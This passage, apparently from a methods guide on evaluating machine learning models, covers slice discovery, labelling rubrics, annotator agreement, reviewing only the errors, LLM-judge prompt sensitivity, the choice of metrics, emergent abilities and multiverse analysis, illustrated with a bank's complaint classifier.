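| Credit (30,000) | 24 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval (690) | 29 | 0 of 5 | none passed | 0 of 41 |

The plain search mostly returned slices barely above the minimum size of 20, and almost all of them failed on the testing data. Small slices have the noisiest scores, and this noise makes them fill the top of any list of the worst results, just as it inflates the best of several scores. The full search did far better on the larger data sets, but when it had fewer than 2,500 items to search, the test removed almost every slice. Some of the removed slices may have been real, since a test with little data often misses true differences.

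After splitting the data, the user of SubROC still sets the minimum slice size and decides how strongly to favour large slices. The program can also search for slices on which a model does unusually well, so a team could use it to find a flattering slice as easily as a failing one.

### How often people's explanations hold up

Slice Finder and SubROC describe slices by features already recorded in the data. Photographs often lack such records, so other programs group similar images on which a model tends to fail, and a person then has to say what the images have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested how often people get this right.

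The researchers used a model that detects objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two slice-discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more by picking misclassified images at random. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each viewed 20 images from each of 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced each slice. For every slice, they described a group on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three students reviewed each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses in total.

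The researchers then looked for up to 40 images that matched each description, whether or not the model had got them right. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other hypotheses. They called a hypothesis correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that kind of object.

Only 51% of the hypotheses were correct. The share was 73% for slices from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors, and only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The 20-point standard is itself a choice, but the three methods ranked in the same order under every alternative the researchers tried.

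Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were right, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suspect this happens because the programs look for errors. If a program displays 20 snowy photographs in which the model missed a stop sign, most people will blame the snow. But the program may have left out hundreds of snowy photographs in which the model detected the sign.

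People also saw different things in the same images. All three participants gave the same explanation for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones. *HiBug2* (2025), which presents another slice-discovery program, warns that error slices have no ground truth, since people may define and label the attributes of the same data very differently. Some newer methods are designed to depend less on the viewer's interpretation. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works with models that first predict named concepts and then base their answers on them, so it can trace errors to particular concepts. *GH-ESD* (2025) treats each candidate slice as a hypothesis and adds a statistical check.

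### Why look at the errors at all

Allowing only slices that researchers name in advance would be a strict response, but it would limit analysts to the groups they already suspect, as Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) point out in *Divisi*. One data scientist they interviewed had measured disparities in medical records that contained thousands of diagnosis codes. The data scientist's team used the literature to justify its selection and included the codes already known to show disparities, so it could not find new disparities among the codes it left out.

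Sivaraman and colleagues therefore treat the search for subgroups as exploratory analysis, which generates ideas, and keep it separate from hypothesis testing. They gave 13 data scientists a tool for this kind of search, called Divisi. The participants particularly valued discovering the importance of variables they had not expected to matter.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten edits to the facts stored in a language model and compared the edited model with the original. A standard benchmark of yes-or-no questions about personality and values showed almost no change. In longer answers, however, the edited model often digressed to Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania.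 An evaluator planning slices in advance would have had little reason to include biographies of entertainers.

Pope and colleagues used one set of prompts to find differences between edited and original models, and new prompts to test those differences. For each of 135 topics, a language model read pairs of answers from the first set and proposed a difference. A language model judge, which was not told which model had written each answer, then used that description to score answers to the new prompts. An average of 41 of the 135 proposed differences passed after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A description that passes helps to tell the models apart, but parts of it may still be wrong.

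When they repeated this with a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, the language model still proposed a difference for every topic, but none of the 135 proposed differences passed.

### From a discovered slice to a reported finding

A slice found by reading through errors is a hypothesis. Before testing it, the researcher has to define it precisely enough for a program to apply. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for suspected causes of a model's failures. The system specifies the claim, the rule for which items belong to the slice, the expected direction of the effect, the statistical test, the smallest effect that counts and the kind of evidence required, then runs the test as written. On a chart-reading task, one of the nine possible warning signs it screened remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On a word-sorting task,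 seven of 15 did. On an audio task, the system could not confirm any of its explanations.

The test also needs data that played no part in the choice of slice, but Liu and colleagues tested their explanations on the same cases that had suggested them. They did so because the held-out data contained too few examples of each slice for real effects to pass the test. They acknowledge that separate data would have been cleaner, and they did use unseen cases to test the repairs they made to each model. Fixing the test in advance stops anyone from adjusting it, but a pattern that someone noticed in a set of cases will usually show up again when they test those cases.

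Setting data aside makes estimates less precise. In simulations in *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025), estimates from a separate sample had much wider margins of error than estimates that reused the data. Statisticians who study subgroups in clinical trials have developed methods that use more of the data. Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, start with everyone and test whether the average benefit is above a chosen value. If the test fails, the analyst removes part of the group and uses the data on the people removed to decide where to cut next. Data on the people who remain have not influenced the group's boundary, so they can be used to test the group fairly. The method divides one allowed error rate among all the tests, so the chance of reporting a group without that benefit stays at or below that rate. *Inference for Standard Trial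 Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) instead reuses all the data and corrects the estimate by simulating how the selection would have gone if the data had been slightly different.

Researchers should then report the slices that failed as well as those that passed. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, explored one part of its data and ran 30 pre-specified tests on another. After correction, 29 effects were confirmed. The remaining one was in the expected direction but had a corrected p-value of 0.14, and the study reported it as unconfirmed. Researchers should also report how many slices they examined and, if a slice depends on a cut-off, the results at neighbouring cut-offs. A reader who saw the table of long questions above would not conclude that A is simply better on long questions.

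The bank's team noticed only afterwards that its classifier caught 40% of urgent phone calls and 84% of urgent emails. The team can still be confident that the classifier does worse on calls. "Arrived by phone" has no cut-off to adjust, and the gap is more than five standard errors, too large to be luck even if the team had looked at hundreds of slices. The 40% figure is much less certain, because 16 out of 40 is compatible with a true recall of about 25% to 55%. Before claiming that the classifier fails mainly on calls longer than ten minutes, the team would need to label a new batch of calls.

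## Labelling rubrics and who decides what counts as an error

Before a bank's annotators can label a new batch of phone calls, they have to agree on what "urgent" means. Their rubric covers lost access to money, theft and legal threats, but it leaves borderline cases open, and whoever decides those cases determines part of the classifier's score. For example, a customer whose card failed for an hour has, strictly speaking, lost access to money, and one who says "my solicitor will enjoy hearing this" may or may not be threatening legal action.

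### The parts of a rubric

A rubric has to specify the unit that receives a single label. The bank labels whole complaints, but it could label single sentences or a customer's entire correspondence. If a customer sends three emails about one theft and the classifier flags only the last, it has caught one of three urgent complaints if each email is labelled separately, or the one urgent customer if the entire correspondence gets a single label.

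A labelling rubric needs categories. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on difficult medical cases and used a language model to grade each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 5 matches the reference diagnosis or is more specific, a 4 gets the disease right but misses a secondary detail, and a 3 contains a major error. Medical synonyms count as the same diagnosis. The researchers treated 4 and 5 as correct, reasoning that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. A stricter team could defend accepting only a 5, which would lower each system's accuracy or leave it unchanged.

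*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that measures how often language models comply with harmful requests, has rules for borderline answers. A harmful answer counts even if it comes with warnings, but a vague or very short one does not. Faulty code counts if it is clearly an attempt at what the user wanted. Written instructions alone do not count if the request was for code. The benchmark's creators developed these rules over several months, often adding or refining one after they met a case that the earlier version did not cover. A good rubric is hard to write any other way. But each refinement changes some labels, and researchers who can see which system gains from it can stop refining when they like the result.

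An output may fit several categories, so the rubric needs to specify the order in which to apply them. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that sorts image classifiers' mistakes by type and assigns each mistake the least severe type that fits. Starting from the most severe type would make the same mistakes look worse.

Other outputs fit no category. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 72 of them right and refuses the other 20. Its accuracy is 90% if refusals are left out and 72% if they count as errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical tests that sometimes return an unclear result. It warns that discarding those results will probably bias the estimate, and suggests, as one option, calculating performance twice, once with the unclear results as positive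 and once as negative. A language model used as a labeller also sometimes fails to return its verdict in the required format. If a program cannot read the verdict, the researcher must ask again, drop the item or assign it a label.

### Writing a rubric and applying it

There is freedom both in writing a rubric, such as choosing a cut-off of 4, and in applying it, such as deciding whether a particular diagnosis deserves a 3 or a 4. Outsiders can read a published rubric and object to its cut-off, but they cannot see the many small decisions annotators made when applying it. Adding detail to the rubric settles some of those decisions in writing. If a bank's rubric defines lost access to money as more than 24 hours without it, annotators no longer have to decide whether a card that failed for an hour counts.

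The choice of categories also affects how much annotators appear to agree. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), a test of AI systems that act as doctors, two physicians independently graded the diagnoses in the same 80 outputs on a five-grade scale. They gave the same grade 71% of the time. When the researchers merged the top two grades into one category and the bottom three into another, agreement rose to 91%.

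A language model might not apply the rubric it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether answers were safe. The models could use new information, but their verdicts mostly stayed the same when they were given a definition of safety that conflicted with the one they had already learned. A team using such a judge could publish a carefully written rubric and still get labels that don't follow it.

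### Hiding the source of an output

Annotators who know which system produced an output can favour it without noticing. Medical researchers have studied this problem for years, because the people who assess patients in a trial may know who received the new treatment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review, reports that for yes-or-no outcomes requiring judgement, odds ratios (a standard measure of a treatment's effect) were 36% more favourable in trials that did not clearly prevent assessors from knowing the treatment. That estimate comes from a single study, and its plausible range is 4% to 57%. Studies that combined objective and subjective outcomes found almost no difference. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, another review, concludes from comparisons within the same trials that assessors who know the treatment probably exaggerate its benefits.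 Deciding whether a complaint is urgent requires judgement, so the bank should expect the larger effect.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured how authorship labels affect judgements of writing. They showed 556 people and 13 language models pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in English translation and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. They kept the passages the same and varied only the information about who wrote them.

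| Information about the authors | People choosing the AI passage | Language models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Labels also affect how language models score their own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score sets of story ingredients, which contain no prose style that could reveal their source. On a seven-point scale, sets averaged about 4.9 when the prompt said the model had selected them itself and 4.5 when it said another model had, whether or not this was true. Without labels, the models' apparent preference for their own sets largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two models whose scores hardly varied. Naming real models can have a larger effect. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni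 and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, found that putting the wrong model's name on blog posts shifted models' votes by up to 50 percentage points.

Outputs can still reveal which system produced them after the names are removed. A simple program matched 51% of selections to the correct one of Chae and colleagues' ten models using only the chosen ingredients, whereas guessing would match 10%. Ordinary prose probably reveals more. Mixing outputs from different systems in random order helps. The bank's annotators should also label the new calls without seeing whether the classifier flagged them.

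### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually check a rubric by giving the same items to two annotators and counting how often they agree. This can mislead when one category is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 100 of 1,000 complaints as urgent:

| | B: urgent | B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: urgent | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A: not urgent | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

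They agree on 920 complaints, or 92%. But two people who each picked 100 complaints at random would agree on "urgent" for 1% of them (10% × 10%) and on "not urgent" for 81% (90% × 90%), which makes 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

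Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. If the annotators had each marked half the complaints as urgent and still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. Readers therefore need to know how common each category is before they can interpret a kappa. Verbal labels such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80 are only conventions.

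In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked five language models' answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect. Depending on the model, pairs of physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers on average, but the average kappa was only 0.56 to 0.66. The two measures differed most for the two least accurate models, which got 14% and 17% of answers right.

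### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Kappa uses only the annotators' labels, so it cannot detect a mistake that both of them make. Suppose 30 of the 860 complaints that both annotators marked as not urgent were polite messages from customers who had lost access to their savings. Kappa would still be 0.56. If the same annotators also labelled the training set, the classifier would learn to mark such complaints as not urgent, and the test would count those answers as correct.

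In a worked example from the FDA's guidance, a new medical test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients, which gives a kappa of 0.87. According to a definitive test, both are wrong about seven of those 211. The new test makes eight errors in total, so comparing it with the older test exposes only one of them.

Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of disagreements. Nori and colleagues had physicians check 112 of their automated judge's verdicts, and found kappas of 0.70 for diagnoses by their AI system and 0.87 for diagnoses by human doctors. In four of the five disagreements, the judge had rejected a diagnosis that the physicians accepted. Errors that mostly go one way shift a score more than errors in both directions, which partly cancel out. For this reason, the FDA recommends publishing the full two-by-two table and separate agreement rates for positive and negative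 cases.

### Reviewing only the errors

Annotators make mistakes, so researchers have good reason to recheck labels after a test. They naturally start with the items the model got wrong, which are few and often include obvious labelling mistakes. Suppose a model's answers match the labels on 900 of 1,000 items. Reviewers go through the other 100 and decide that in 40 cases the model was right and the label wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to 94%.

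All 40 corrections may be justified. But some of the 900 labels that the model matched may also be wrong, and the model was given credit for those. If 36 of them are wrong, a review of all 1,000 items would give an accuracy of (900 + 40 − 36) / 1,000, or 90.4%. Because the model has nine times as many matches as errors, mislabelling in about 4.4% of the matches would be enough to cancel the whole improvement.

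Reviewing only the errors can never lower the score. In medical testing this is called discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against using it to revise results. The agency notes that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. In the example above, a coin would overturn about 50 of the 100 errors and bring accuracy to 95%, which is higher than the score after careful review. In the FDA's own example, rechecking only the nine patients on whom the tests disagreed would raise the new test's apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test matched the definitive test in 96.4% of all 220 patients.

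The remedy is to check at least some of the cases that agree, as the FDA and Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) both recommend. A random sample of 225 of the 900 would contain about nine of the 36 mislabelled cases, enough to estimate the corrected accuracy to within about two percentage points. Reviewers should see these cases mixed in with the errors, without knowing which are which. The FDA adds that the second check must be definitive, which a panel of annotators rarely is.

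### The remaining mistakes on ImageNet

Researchers sometimes have to relabel a dataset. ImageNet, for example, originally had one label per photograph, although many photographs show several things. Experts later reviewed 20,000 of the images and decided which predictions from 70 models were acceptable. A newer model could still lose credit for a correct answer that none of those 70 had given.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one large classifier made on these images. The five reviewers, all authors of the paper, saw each image with the model's prediction, its confidence and the accepted labels. If no earlier panel had considered a prediction, they discussed any disagreement and then voted, recording a tie as "unclear". In one case they accepted "taxi" for a car whose only obvious sign of being one was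 its yellow colour. They had identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up its taxis.

The reviewers decided that in 298 of the 676 cases (44%), the model was right, the answer was unclear or the original label was faulty. These decisions raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. Leaving the labels alone would have been hard to defend. The reviewers reached the same verdict on 92 of 198 new predictions by a second model, and on 47 of 100 errors sampled from a newer set of images.

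Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only images where a model's prediction had been marked wrong. They acknowledge that they never checked for wrong labels that every model had predicted. The first classifier matched the accepted labels on about 19,300 images. If about 1.5% of those matches should have counted as errors, they would cancel out all 298 corrections, and the review gives no estimate of the true rate. The reviewers also knew which label came from the model. They could have hidden this by showing the competing labels in random order.

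Reviewing only one competitor's errors can also distort comparisons. The second model scored 98.1% on the labels the panel had corrected for the first model, and 98.6% after the panel reviewed the second model's new predictions. That review increased its lead over the first model from 0.2 to 0.7 points. On 1,000 images that human experts had also labelled, the relabelling raised the best human's score only from 97.3% to 97.4%, which left both models ahead. This comparison is fairer than it looks because an earlier panel had already reviewed the human's answers.

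### Twelve prompts for one judge

When a language model does the labelling, the wording of its prompt matters as well as the rubric. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label each answer as harmful or not harmful, using 12 prompts. All 12 defined a harmful answer as one with specific, actionable information that would enable the harmful behaviour. The prompts varied in whether the judge had to assess the answer claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether it was given the role of an experienced safety expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations. The study produced 28,812 judgements, and Zhang left out the 4.6% that were unreadable.

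The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that were labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt, a swing of 24.2 points. The average swing for the six models was 13.4 points. Most of this variation came from details of wording. Results from three versions of the same kind of prompt could differ by up to 20.1 points, even though the main change was rewording phrases like "senior AI safety evaluator" as "seasoned content safety specialist". The table shows three of the 12 prompts, all of which gave the judge an expert role.

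| Model tested | Claim by claim, version 1 | Claim by claim, version 3 | Whole answer, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 21.1% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 18.7% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

The rates in the first two columns differ greatly, but the models come in the same order apart from one tie. Zhang compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Six models form 15 pairs, so the average tau of 0.89 means that two prompts disagree, on average, about the order of fewer than one pair.

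Rates change more than rankings because a stricter prompt in effect lowers the threshold for calling an answer harmful. Most models have some answers near the threshold, so their rates rise together. Two models change places only if their rates were already close or if one has many more borderline answers. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar rates, and they change places in the last column. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts.

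A stable ranking is little help to someone who needs the rate itself. If a company released only models with harmful-response rates below 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass under three of the prompts and fail under nine. Comparing studies that used different prompts can also reverse the ranking. Kimi K2.5 had a lower rate than GLM-5 under every prompt, but a study that tested Kimi K2.5 with the second prompt in the table would report 12.1%, and one that tested GLM-5 with the first would report 7.9%.

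Much of the instability comes from the 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, for which the harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six models' average rate varied. HarmBench's creators judge these answers with a program that checks for passages closely matching the original, rather than with a language model, because they found it too hard to distinguish an attempt to copy a text from a work inspired by it. Anyone who follows their procedure should therefore see less variation than Zhang did.

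Zhang had no human labels to compare with the 12 sets of verdicts, so the study cannot show which prompt is the most accurate.

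## Metrics, thresholds and exclusions, and how to show every result they allow

After labelling the outputs, a team still has to turn the labels into a number. Two people with the same outputs and labels can do this differently and disagree about which of two classifiers is better.

### One set of labels, two winners

Suppose the bank compares its classifier, A, with a rival, B, on the 2,000 test complaints. A confusion matrix counts how often each one was right and wrong about each kind of complaint:

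| | A flags | A does not flag | B flags | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (200) | 150 | 50 | 110 | 90 |
| Not urgent (1,800) | 70 | 1,730 | 20 | 1,780 |

B sorts 1,890 complaints correctly and A sorts 1,880, so B has the higher accuracy, at 94.5% to A's 94.0%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is twice the number of urgent complaints caught, divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number that are urgent. A has the higher F1 score, at 300/420, or 0.71, compared with 220/330, or 0.67, for B. F1 doesn't count the complaints that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged, and B's advantage in accuracy comes entirely from those complaints.

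The team can also calculate F1 for the "not urgent" class, which is 0.97 for both classifiers. Macro averaging takes the mean of the two classes' F1 scores, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. On this measure A scores higher, 0.84 to 0.82. Micro averaging calculates F1 from the pooled counts of both classes. When every item has exactly one label, this equals accuracy, and B again scores higher. If a paper reported only "F1" for B, the figure could therefore be 0.67, 0.82 or 0.945. The team faces the same choice with slices: A's recall is 75% over all urgent complaints, but the mean of its recall on emails (84%) and on phone calls (40%) is 62%.

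Both classifiers score each complaint and flag those above a threshold, which the team can change. Suppose A would flag 130 complaints with a stricter threshold, 115 of them urgent, and B would flag 220 with a looser threshold, 156 of them urgent.

| Complaints flagged by each | A: accuracy | A: F1 | B: accuracy | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 95.0% | 0.70 | 94.5% | 0.67 |
| 220 | 94.0% | 0.71 | 94.6% | 0.74 |

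Now A wins on both metrics if each classifier flags 130 complaints, and B wins on both if each flags 220.

The bank can settle the matter by deciding how serious each kind of mistake is. Accuracy gives a missed complaint and a false alarm equal weight. At the original thresholds, A misses 40 fewer urgent complaints than B and raises 50 more false alarms, so A is the better choice if a miss is more than 1.25 times as bad as a false alarm. It surely is when the customer has no access to money. The bank can fix the relative weight of the two mistakes before it tests anything, then use the validation set to find the threshold with the lowest weighted total of mistakes.

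### Baselines, tuning and exclusions

A score means little without a baseline, a simpler method to compare it with. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed earlier attempts to predict how far posts spread on Twitter. One study reported high accuracy at predicting which posts would pass a set number of re-posts, but a naive baseline also did extremely well. Another reported a "huge" improvement over its baselines, although its F1 score was below 50%.

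Researchers can also weaken a baseline without meaning to. Hofman and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning its competitors. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) repeated a comparison of optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. How the optimizers compared depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. A researcher who tries 50 learning rates for a new optimizer and one for the old may find a gain that holds up on fresh data but comes entirely from the extra tuning. According to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, reported gains often come from settings like the learning rate.

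Leaving out items can also raise a score. Martin and colleagues built a model to predict how many re-posts a post would get, and measured it by R², the share of the variation between posts that a model accounts for. R² was 0.42 on all 852 million posts and 0.48 on the 183 million for which they had complete user and content information. The restriction is reasonable, and those posts received 72% of all re-posts. Martin and colleagues reported both scores, but a reader who saw only the 0.48 would not know that it left out nearly four-fifths of the posts.

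### Almost perfect and rather poor

In *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), Hofman, Sharma and Watts measured how much such choices matter by varying the task, the metric and the cut-offs while using the same Twitter data and one simple model. The model predicts a post's spread from how well the same person's earlier posts did. It was close to 100% accurate at predicting whether a post gets ten re-posts, but had an R² of about 35% for predicting how many it gets. Hofman and colleagues repeated these two figures in 2023.

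Both figures are true because they have different baselines. Fewer than 3% of the posts reached ten re-posts, so a program that always answered "no" would be more than 97% accurate. Suppose that 3,000 of 100,000 posts reach ten, and that a model picks out 2,000 posts and is right about 1,200 of them. It makes 800 false alarms and misses 1,800 (60%) of the successful posts, but its accuracy is still 97.4%.

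R² has a different starting point:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

Always guessing the average gives an R² of zero, so an R² of 35% means that the model removes 35% of that guess's squared error. Predicting the number of re-posts is also harder than predicting which side of ten it falls on, because R² also depends on whether the model can tell a post with 50 re-posts from one with 5,000.

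Even the accuracy figure can look better or worse depending on the baseline. The 2017 essay compares its classifiers with a program that always predicts success. With the cut-off at ten, that program would be right less than 3% of the time, so almost any model would look good by comparison.

Researchers can also change what they are predicting and still describe it the same way. Some studies predict a post's spread after observing its early spread, which works much better than using only information available beforehand. Hofman, Sharma and Watts point out that this identifies which posts will keep spreading but doesn't explain why they succeed. It is useful for early detection, but its estimand differs from that of a prediction made before the post starts to spread.

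Martin and colleagues prefer R² because it needs no cut-off between success and failure, so nobody can pick an easy one. That is a good reason when the aim is to predict how widely a post spreads. If a newsroom only needs to know which posts will pass ten re-posts, the cut-off is part of the question, and precision and recall would be far more informative than accuracy. The 2017 essay recommends reporting several metrics.

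### The dispute over emergent abilities

An all-or-nothing metric can make steady progress look sudden. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produced the apparent jumps in ability.

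Their argument is easiest to see with a five-token answer. If a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵, and the average number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − *p*).

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
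| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, and the last column falls by one token each time. The middle column barely changes at first and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family of models. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger, but when they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens needing correction, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that small models that had seemed unable to do the task scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

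Some later work supported them. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems and found that scores stayed near zero and then jumped. Yet a trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' accuracy on every step except the last, which suggests that small errors were accumulating from step to step. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reanalysis of several thousand models on a public leaderboard that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks.

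Other jumps still appeared when the metric was changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed three models through training on two sets of exam questions. The models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. The probability they gave to the correct option, a metric with no threshold, began to rise at a similar point.

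Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On some tasks the copies fell into two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that had not, and the clusters remained under a continuous metric. Larger models learned the skill more often. The number of training runs is therefore another choice that affects the result, because a researcher who trains one model of each size may see a sudden jump where the average of many runs would rise gradually.

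*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the probability of the correct answer rose abruptly during training, at a different moment for each random seed. The researchers then took a model from just before its jump and gave it the attention patterns from just after. These patterns determine which earlier words the model draws on. Replacing them recovered most of the improvement, so something inside the model had changed. The largest model had only 410 million parameters. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence.

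### Running every defensible analysis

Reporting two or three metrics shows only a few of the possible results, because each metric can be combined with every other analysis choice. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, defined in a quotation in *IPMAN* (2026) as running an analysis on all the data sets that different reasonable processing choices would produce. Researchers now vary the statistical model as well. In an analysis of this kind, nearly all the survival-prediction methods came first or second under some combination of 288 choices.

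Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, turned a closely related idea into a procedure. A specification is one complete set of choices.

1. The researcher lists the specifications that are justified in theory, statistically valid and not redundant.
2. The researcher runs them all and plots the results in order from lowest to highest. A grid under the curve shows which choices produced each result.
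3. The researcher tests whether the curve as a whole differs from what chance would produce if there were no effect.

The bank's team already has a very small specification curve. It could report recall on all complaints or only on emails, and it could count legal threats as urgent or not:

| Recall | Complaints included | Legal threats count as urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | All | Yes |
| 83% | All | No |
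| 84% | Emails only | Yes |
| 96% | Emails only | No |

The 96% is the highest of the four possible figures in the table. Either choice alone adds eight or nine points, and both together add 21.

The average of the four is about 84%, but the bank has no use for it. *IPMAN* distinguishes reading a multiverse for its estimates from reading it to learn which choices matter. It reports that scholars tend to favour the second reading, and argues that the usual charts support it badly. Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations of choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) ran 960 for one text-classification study and had to spread them over six charts. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) draws specification curves for ten published papers, and makes its grids easier to read by showing only the three choices that most often overturned each result.

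The third step requires comparing the significant results with what chance could produce, as well as counting them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* gives an example that tests whether birth order affects how readily people return favours. About 10% of the specifications gave a significant effect, twice the 5% that chance would produce on average. But the specifications share most of their data, so one unlucky sample can make many of them significant together. The researchers therefore created 500 data sets by randomly shuffling birth order among the participants, which removes any real effect, and ran every specification on each one. They could then compare the real curve with the curves produced by chance alone.

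### An experiment with 2,430 versions

Vaccaro applied the method to language models to test whether they show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen earlier. People who are first asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 km usually give a higher estimate of its length than people who are first asked about 500 km.

The simulation combined nine models from three families, three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or nothing), three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 specifications. For each, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards it. Studies of people typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6.

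The results ranged from strongly negative to above 1.0, where a negative value means that estimates moved away from the anchor. Depending on the specifications they reported, researchers could conclude that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether the effect is real.

Noise alone can widen the range. If all 2,430 specifications had the same true index and their results were independent, the highest would typically lie about three and a half standard errors above the average. Also, only the outlier rule is a choice about how to analyse existing data. The other choices define 1,215 different experiments, and a model may well anchor on one question and not on another, which would be a finding about the model. It would be a mistake to report a few of those experiments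 as evidence about language models in general.

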